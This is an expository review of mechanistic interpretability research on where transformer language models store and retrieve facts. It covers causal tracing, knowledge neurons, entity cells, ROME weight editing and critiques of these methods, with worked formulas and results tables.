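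Recent models do not need all their layers for this step. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that a subject's representation must pass through before the model can produce the answer. Removing any layer from this set makes the model worse at producing the answer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets contain several layers but leave out most of the model's layers.

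The balance between MLP and attention layers also seems to differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of test on 17 models, with 100 correctly completed facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, early MLP layers again mattered most at the subject's last token. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model derived from it, the earliest attention layers contributed more. The evidence for Qwen is somewhat mixed. Restoring the output of early attention layers in a damaged run helped a lot, but cutting those layers off did little harm, and Choe and colleagues needed a third, more drastic intervention to confirm the layers' role.

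### From the subject to the answer

To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They set the earlier tokens' relevance scores to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. They did this in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could easily get through in the next.

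Blocking the words of the relation reduced the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject's tokens reduced it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the last token of the prompt already contains the information that the prompt asks about an owner when it receives information from "Music". The 60% is somewhat inflated because GPT-type models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. With the first token left open, the largest drop was 40%. In GPT-2, blocking every token of the subject except its last one usually left the answer intact, which supports using the position of the subject's last token as the subject representation.

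To find out what attention retrieves from the subject, Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's addition at the last position into token scores and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, the top token matched the answer in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject cut GPT-2's attention figure to 30.2%.

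When attention extracted the right token, that token ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject representation, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked token. Extraction also depends on the early layers. When the researchers gave the attention layers a subject representation from before the MLP layers had added much, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes extraction as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan played, for example, the wording of the question may raise the scores of all sports, while his name raises the score of basketball in particular. Basketball then has the highest total, even if neither contribution would be enough on its own.

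Some of the facts seem to be stored in the attention layers. Each of these layers contains several attention heads, each with its own weights. For 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly link a token of the subject's name to the answer. One such head links "iPod" to "Apple". Another produces "Amsterdam" for the theologian Philippus van Limborch from the token "van", and a head that the model uses for many prompts links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Such links would work just as well for a Sven who appears nowhere in the training data. A model can therefore complete the third step even when its MLP layers have added nothing about the person.

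### Why a name has to become one subject

Few names are a single token, and the tokens of a name are often misleading on their own. The basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan show why a model cannot just add up what it associates with each part of a name. Suppose that a neuron should respond to basketball players, and that the tokens "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" contribute the amounts $m$, $t$, $j$ and $d$ to its input. To respond to both players, it needs totals above some threshold $\theta$:

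$$m + j > \theta, \qquad t + d > \theta$$

Adding these together and regrouping gives

$$(m + d) + (t + j) > 2\theta$$

At least one of the two brackets must then also exceed $\theta$, so the neuron responds to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" as well. To avoid this, the model has to detect that two tokens occur together, which a nonlinear function makes possible. Let $M$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $J$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(M + J - 1)$ is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone with only one of the two names.

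In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied how a trained model solves this problem. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave an example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, and they acknowledge that these may have included some lucky guesses.

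A Google DeepMind team studied how a model recalls an athlete's sport and found that attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) brings the first name to the position of the surname. For names with two tokens, the result is close to a sum of two vectors, one for each token, and the sport is hard to read from it. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation from which a linear map can read the sport with about 90% accuracy. An attention head in layer 16 is then mainly responsible for extracting the sport. When the team replaced everything after that point with a linear map calculated from this head's weights, the model still identified the sport for 98% of the athletes.

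They also removed the text before the name and all attention output from layer 2 onwards. The sport could still be read after layer 6 for 85% of the athletes, and for up to 94% when more MLP layers were included. Five MLP layers can therefore look up the sport for most of the athletes from the two parts of the name alone. The model does this as soon as it has read "Michael Jordan", even when nothing before the name hints at sport. This agrees well with the first step in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but it covers only one relation with three possible answers.

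### Where the search for neurons stopped

The team then tried to work out how the individual neurons in those five layers perform the lookup. They started with the hypothesis that each neuron detects certain full names, as in the ReLU example, and adds all the facts the model stores about those athletes. This was the simplest hypothesis that let one neuron serve several athletes.

This predicts that the neurons do not depend on neurons in earlier layers. But when the Google DeepMind team cut the connections between the MLP layers, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. The idea also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. But when the team suppressed the neurons one at a time and tested nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact barely correlated with its effect on another. The one moderate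 correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both are years. The team also tested neurons that directly affect the extracted sport and respond specifically to the combination of two names. For the median neuron, only about 23% of that specific response arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

Their second idea was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to all others, and that later layers look up this vector. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would then no longer be similar. MLPs that researchers have built to store chosen facts also start from well-separated subject vectors. The layers do partly scramble names: by the team's measure, the output of most of them was 60% to 70% of the way to losing all trace of the original sum. But the sport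 became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, while pure scrambling would leave it unreadable until the lookup began. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for names the model knew than for names it did not, though scrambling should produce outputs of about the same size for both. A weaker version of the idea, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, remains possible but is very hard to test.

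They did find one neuron with a clear meaning. It is in layer 5, and about 89% of the time it is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete. Replacing its activation with an average value raised the prediction penalty on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On ordinary text, however, it also responds to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

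The researchers think they mostly failed to explain the lookup at the level of neurons. A likely reason is that nothing about the name Tim Duncan helps predict which sport George Brett plays, so there is no general rule to learn and no reason for training to produce steps a person would recognize. We also expect no recognizable steps in the constructions where every neuron contributes a little to every fact.

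### Entity cells

A more recent study suggests that some very well-known subjects do have a neuron to themselves, or nearly so. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call entity cells, MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity whatever the prompt says about it. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

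They took 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation $a_i$ of every MLP neuron for each prompt $i$. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they standardized the activations with each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 unrelated prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

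$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z_i)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_i}$$

(The formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The score is high if a neuron's activation is both unusual and steady. A neuron whose $z_i$ average 10 scores 50 if their standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if it is 5. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell for the entity.

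The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, even though the search covered every layer. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. Misspellings of Barack Obama's name mostly led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris in different scripts mostly led to one Paris neuron. This suggests that the neurons don't merely respond to particular tokens.

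A few of the neurons, however, may respond to the last word of a name rather than to the whole name. In the published list of cells, Troy has the same neuron as Helen of Troy, and Madrid has the same one as the football club Atlético de Madrid.

To test whether the model uses the cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number and checked the model's answers about the entity. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123 on a normalized scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, this kind of ablation substantially damaged recall about the cell's own entity without disrupting the model more generally. However, a factor of −3 makes the cell add its value in reverse at three times the usual strength, which is a larger change than switching it off. The test shows that the cell strongly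 influences recall, but the model might still recall the facts if the cell were only switched off.

For the opposite test, they replaced the name in the question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At "X" they inserted an average of many entities' activations, then activated only the Obama cell. They ran this test on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. Activating the correct entity's cell recovered 63.3% of the answers. Inserting the average alone recovered 1.8% (two questions), as did activating another entity's cell.

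They chose the injection strength separately for each entity from nine values, some far beyond a cell's normal range. This makes the result look better than a fixed strength would have, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each of the nine attempts had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 15% of the answers would be correct.

The Obama neuron is in an early layer and may only establish that "X" is Obama, with the many MLP and attention layers after it adding his wife, party and birthplace. The result therefore does not mean that one neuron stores everything about him. Yona and colleagues interpret these neurons as points of access to facts that the model stores more widely. If they are right, the result need not conflict with the failed search in Pythia, which was for the neurons that supply the facts.

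The finding carries over only partly to other models. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but the cells in other model families passed the tests much less often. The injection test in the table counts entities instead of questions and allows up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Cells that pass the ablation test (of 200) | Entities that then pass the injection test |
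|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Qwen has the clearest entity cells, which is odd because Choe and colleagues found that early attention matters more than early MLP layers in Qwen models. The findings could both be correct, since the Qwen model they tested was much smaller and attention has to combine the tokens of a name before an MLP neuron can respond to it. Nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same model.

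Yona and colleagues also tested only popular entities, and they list their use of just two prompts per entity as a further limitation. Most subjects probably cannot have their own cell, because layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 MLP neurons in total (about 19,000 per layer), and Wikidata lists many millions of entities.

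## How strong is the evidence that facts sit in the MLP weights?

Geva and colleagues showed that early MLP layers supply most of what GPT-2 XL and GPT-J add about a subject. But they switched off ten layers at a time, and a layer can be necessary without storing anything, for example because it puts a name into a form that other layers can use. Evidence for the more specific claim that facts sit in the MLP weights comes mainly from searches for neurons that affect single facts, a method called causal tracing, and edits that change a fact by changing one weight matrix.

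### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons that express a given fact. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a blank by reading the words on both sides of it. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every MLP neuron at the position of the blank an attribution score:

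$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the activation in brackets. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and added up the changes in that probability. The score is roughly how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if this neuron's activation were zero.

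Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of the prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used about nine paraphrases per fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until it left an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average of 4.13 therefore mostly reflects the cutoff and does not show that four neurons are enough to hold a fact.

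Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen only for their high activation, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. The drop from zeroing is partly a result of the selection method, because the score used to select the neurons already measures how much the answer's probability falls without them.

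Better evidence comes from text that wasn't used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected web passages that mention both the subject and the object, and hid the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages selected only for mentioning the subject. The neurons were also fairly specific to each fact. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons are probably used for a relation, such as "capital of", across many subjects.

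Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing these neurons' values. They subtracted the old object's word vector and added eight times the new object's. The new object became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons.

Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, at the position where the model produces the answer. In GPT models, early MLP layers add information at the subject's name, and attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt. If BERT works similarly, many knowledge neurons may only strengthen an answer that other parts of the model have already retrieved.

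### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to a rule of English grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Setting it to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not involved them. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the method narrowed them down about equally well.

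Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. They point out that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" often comes before plural nouns, but it can also come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to track how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

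This argument goes further than the evidence. A layer that stores associations between patterns can store both grammatical and factual ones, so finding a neuron for plurals is no reason to doubt that there are neurons for capital cities. Whether a stored association counts as knowledge is also a separate question from where it is stored. The experiment does show that the method isn't specific to facts, since it finds neurons that make a particular word more likely for any reason.

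A more serious problem is that the neurons rarely determine the answer. Zeroing them overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% drop in probability is usually too small to change an answer. If "Dublin" starts at 0.90, it falls only to 0.64.

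### Different questions, different neurons

When Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that paraphrases have in common, they assumed that a fact has such neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption. They searched for neurons separately for each paraphrase of a fact and calculated a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two paraphrases}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

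If the paraphrases of a fact lead to ten neurons and only two of them turn up more than once, the score is 0.2. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. Three versions of the search all classed 77% of the facts in Llama 3 8B as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but scores in Llama 3 8B were low on both sides of it, averaging 0.16 to 0.19 for consistent facts and 0.03 for inconsistent ones.

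They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the neurons found for one question to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure hardly carried over to paraphrases (a score of 0.04, where 1 is best). For consistent facts the score was 0.30. Erasing the neurons found for any of the paraphrases raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 105% on ordinary text, and lowered the score for leaving unrelated questions alone from 0.90 to 0.50.

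Chen and colleagues infer that these neurons correspond to a particular question more than to a fact, and that attention determines which of them become active, which they call query localization. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model uses the same small set of neurons for a fact however someone asks about it.

Finding different neurons for different wordings of a question is weaker evidence against storage at the subject's name. A search at the end of a prompt should give this result, because the hidden states there depend on the whole question. Yona and colleagues looked at the name itself, where later words have no influence, and found that some famous subjects activate the same neuron in different prompts.

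### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model's computation carries a fact, without starting from single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. One example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state and every layer's output. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of "Space Needle", which largely obscures the subject of the prompt. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one value with its saved version from the clean run, and the model computes everything after it as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that value carries information important to the answer.

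Let $P$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,r}$ in the restored run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,r} - P_*$$

For one prompt about the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one value raised the probability to 0.301, the indirect effect of that value would be 0.3.

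Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. These results agree with the three-step account of recall, which Geva and colleagues worked out a year later with different interventions.

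Meng and colleagues tested whether the effect of restoring a hidden state depends on the MLP layers after it. They restored a hidden state at the subject's last token but kept that token's MLP outputs in later layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers barely changed. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no comparable difference. The information in the lowest layers evidently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it can help to produce "Seattle".

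Even so, causal tracing doesn't show which weights store the fact. Researchers restore an MLP layer's saved output, which depends on both the layer's weights and its input, and that input includes whatever earlier layers have added. They also usually restore several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location even less precise. The averages also hide differences between facts. According to Niu and colleagues, many individual facts don't show the clear division between MLP layers at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt.

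### Writing a fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if the middle MLP layers store facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of them. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), alters only the second matrix, $W$, of a single MLP layer. Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

The edit needs two vectors. The vector $k_*$ contains the activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The layer normally adds $Wk_*$ at that position. The vector $v_*$ is what it should add instead. The researchers find it by search: they substitute candidate vectors for the layer's output and adjust them until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that it doesn't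 forget what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the activation vectors that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. This change to $W$ causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for those vectors of any change that turns the output for $k_*$ into $v_*$.

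The added term is an outer product, like the terms that stored birthplaces in the small matrix for Obama and Dante. That matrix also shows how side effects arise. Suppose that it stores Honolulu for Obama's vector $(1,0,0)$ and Florence for Dante's vector $(0,1,0)$, and that we want to move Obama's birthplace to Florence. If we leave out $C$ for simplicity, the edit gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(1,0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

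Obama's vector now returns $(0,1)$, or Florence, and Dante's answer is unchanged. But suppose the singer Bruno Mars, who was also born in Honolulu, has the vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Before the edit, he scored 0.8 for Honolulu and 0.6 for Florence. Afterwards he scores 0 and 1.4, so the edit has changed his answer to Florence too. The more a subject's vector overlaps with Obama's, the more the edit changes its answer.

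Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test such edits. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. An edit counts as effective if the false object becomes more probable than the true one. The researchers repeat this check with reworded prompts to see whether the edit generalizes. They also test whether the true object remains more probable for similar subjects that share it. On 7,500 records, GPT-2 XL scored as follows (in percent).

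| Method | False object wins | False object wins when reworded | True object wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME made the false statement more likely than the true one and changed answers about similar subjects little, while ordinary training often changed those answers too. In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL so that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME with text from models trained on the new fact with a limit on how much the weights could change.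 The ROME text agreed with the new fact more often but was somewhat less fluent.

Before any edit, the model preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases, so the test includes many facts that the model probably didn't know or couldn't recall. ROME still inserted the new answer almost every time, so a successful edit does not require an old fact in the same weights.

Niu and colleagues object that ROME changes an association between particular words. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, the model still answered "dentist" for "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the edited prompts but scored much lower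 on reversals and synonyms like these.

These failures show that an edit doesn't update everything that follows from the new statement, but they don't show that the original fact was stored outside the MLP layers. ROME changes what a layer adds when it receives the vector for Canada, and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" doesn't initially produce that vector. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions, from Canada to Ottawa and from Ottawa to Canada, need separate edits. If pretraining also stores them separately, the model's original knowledge has the same limitation.

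### Tracing doesn't predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best, on average, at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing also shows the largest MLP effects. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing shows that one fact depends mainly on layer 5 and another mainly on layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first and at layer 17 for the second.

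They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately at several layers. For each edit they calculated a rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the false object achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the false object's probability from 0.1 to 0.91 has a rewrite score of 0.9. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

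ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict at most layers. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including ordinary training of one or five layers, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most consistently in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which an edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

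An edit may work far from the fact's original location because the edited layer can add a vector large enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. ROME searches for $v_*$ with the rest of the model in place, so the other layers' contributions already affect which vector it finds. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, a hypothesis they leave for others to test.

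The result from Hase and colleagues refutes the common inference that if editing a layer changes a fact, the layer must have stored that fact. The edit might have worked almost as well in another layer. Causal tracing is also a poor guide for choosing which layer to edit. However, Hase and colleagues do not dispute that tracing shows where information about the subject is present during a run, and they credit it with revealing the role of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Their experiments were limited to short English statements and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

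### Do other model families work the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from GPT models. Choe and colleagues' evidence that Qwen models rely more on early attention was mixed, because cutting off that attention did little harm. They tested this in the layers where restoration effects were most concentrated, by restoring a hidden state and measuring how much of the effect disappeared when they held either attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values.

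| Model | Effect lost with attention held | Effect lost with MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On these figures, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two with a Qwen design. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, since information can reach the same place through other attention layers. They give more weight to their version of Geva and colleagues' attributes-rate test, which zeroes five adjacent layers at a time. In the Qwen models, zeroing the early attention layers substantially reduced the attributes rate.

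But zeroing early attention also changes the input to every later MLP layer, so the loss may occur because those layers no longer receive usable input. The two results would be consistent if early attention prepared the subject's representation and the MLP layers then used it to look up the fact. Early attention may do this partly by combining the tokens of a name, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it still had the larger restoration effect in the Qwen models when Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts with single-token subjects.

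Models from the same family can differ in which early layers they depend on. In the zeroing test, Llama 3.1 8B depended mainly on early MLP layers, but the smaller Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention. A DeepSeek model built on Llama resembled Llama, while one built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model depended on both kinds of layer. Choe and colleagues found that MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size did not consistently predict the pattern. The results show that "early MLP layers store the facts" is too simple a rule for all transformers, but they do not establish what Qwen's early attention layers contribute.

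### More than one route to the same fact

If a model can compute the same fact in several ways, Hase and colleagues' puzzle may have a different solution. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for these alternative ways and for the smallest set of layers a subject needs. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

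They first looked for the earliest layer whose output at the name was sufficient, meaning that the model still said "German" when they copied that output into all the later layers. In the example, this was layer 9. Then they looked for layers they could skip. They sent the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" straight to a later layer and filled the skipped layers with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. When they jumped to layer 5, the model answered "English", so the jump had left out something necessary. A jump to layer 4 still gave "German", and the next successful jump went from there to layer 8.

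For most facts, the necessary layers were not all next to each other. When the researchers let the search continue past the point where the answer was normally available, they usually found at least one other set of layers that also worked. These alternatives were longer and ended later. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, because an edit may succeed by changing a step the computation needs, even if the fact is stored at another step.

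Each layer in this experiment contains both attention and an MLP, so the experiment cannot show which of the two supplies the fact. The alternative routes appear only when researchers force the model to skip layers, and there is no evidence that the model uses them in a normal run. Still, they make it harder to interpret experiments that remove part of a model. If the model still recalls a fact after losing a layer, that layer may have held the fact, with another route taking over once it was removed.

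The additive mechanisms in *Summing Up the Facts* raise a related difficulty. Several parts of the model could be important for the same fact without any of them holding all of it.

### Needed, writable or exclusive

Saying that MLP layers store facts can mean that recall needs the outputs of those layers, that a fact can be written into their weights, or that a fact is located only there. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

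There is good evidence that recall needs MLP outputs in GPT and Llama models, and Choe and colleagues' table suggests the same for Qwen models. This alone doesn't show that the MLP weights contain the facts. The most direct support comes from the Google DeepMind team's test on athletes, in which MLP layers could look up most of the athletes' sports with very little help from attention. This evidence is strong, but it covers only one relation.

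ROME showed that researchers can write a fact into an MLP layer, at least in the sense that the model repeats it and applies it to reworded prompts. But these edits work at almost any layer, so they show what the weights can hold, as constructed MLPs do, and give little evidence of where pretraining put the original fact.

The general claim that facts are stored only in MLP layers is probably false. Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose weights link names directly to answers, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about as many facts per parameter without MLP layers as with them. The natural test for a particular fact is to delete the MLP weights thought to hold it. If they hold the only copy, the model should no longer recall the fact in answer to any question, but should otherwise work as before. Chen and colleagues' attempts fell well short of this, but this may be because their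 search found the wrong neurons.

Causal tracing and the search for necessary layers also work only on facts that the model already completes correctly, such as Obama's birthplace, since otherwise there is no correct prediction to damage and restore. They therefore can't show whether the weights contain a trace of a rare subject whose birthplace the model gets wrong.

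## Why would training store nothing for a subject it never showed?

For a subject like Brenda Johnston, the training procedure is a better clue than causal tracing to what the weights store. Pretraining changes the weights only in response to text, and for a single weight matrix we can calculate exactly which inputs each change affects. The derivation is simple, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces it to 1960s work on the perceptron, an early neural network.

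### How one training input changes a matrix

Take a matrix $W$ that turns an input $h$ into an output $y = Wh$, and let $L$ be the prediction penalty. Each output entry is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$, so a small change in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $y_i$ in proportion to $h_j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, h_j$$

If $\delta$ is the vector of the error terms $\partial L / \partial y_i$, the whole gradient is the outer product $\delta h^{\top}$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore adds $e h^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $e = -\eta\delta$ is a small correction to the output. This has the same form as the terms that stored birthplaces in the matrix for Obama and Dante, with the input as the key and the correction as the value. After $T$ training inputs,

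$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t h_t^{\top}, \qquad Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(h_t \cdot x)$$

where $W_0$ contains the random initial weights and $x$ is any new input. The response to $x$ is a sum of old corrections, each weighted by how much $x$ overlaps with the input that caused it. If $x$ is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and only $W_0 x$ remains. As Irie and colleagues point out, what the layer learned then contributes nothing to the output.

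Even the initial weights, $W_0$, may shrink to almost nothing during training. Training often includes weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If that number is 0.99999, half a million steps shrink $W_0$ to about 0.7% of its original size.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) notes that the relation between gradient and input holds for any fully connected layer in a deep network. In an MLP layer, it applies to each matrix separately. The inputs to $W_{\text{in}}$ are hidden states, and the inputs to $W_{\text{out}}$ are neuron activations.

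The table of token vectors at the bottom of a language model meets the condition exactly, because looking up a token is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 in that token's place, and the vectors for two different tokens are always orthogonal. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) studied tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever in its training text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. In models with separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, the input vector of an absent token either shrinks towards zero through weight decay or keeps its initial value. In a version of OLMo, the length of a token's input vector closely tracked how often the token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude.

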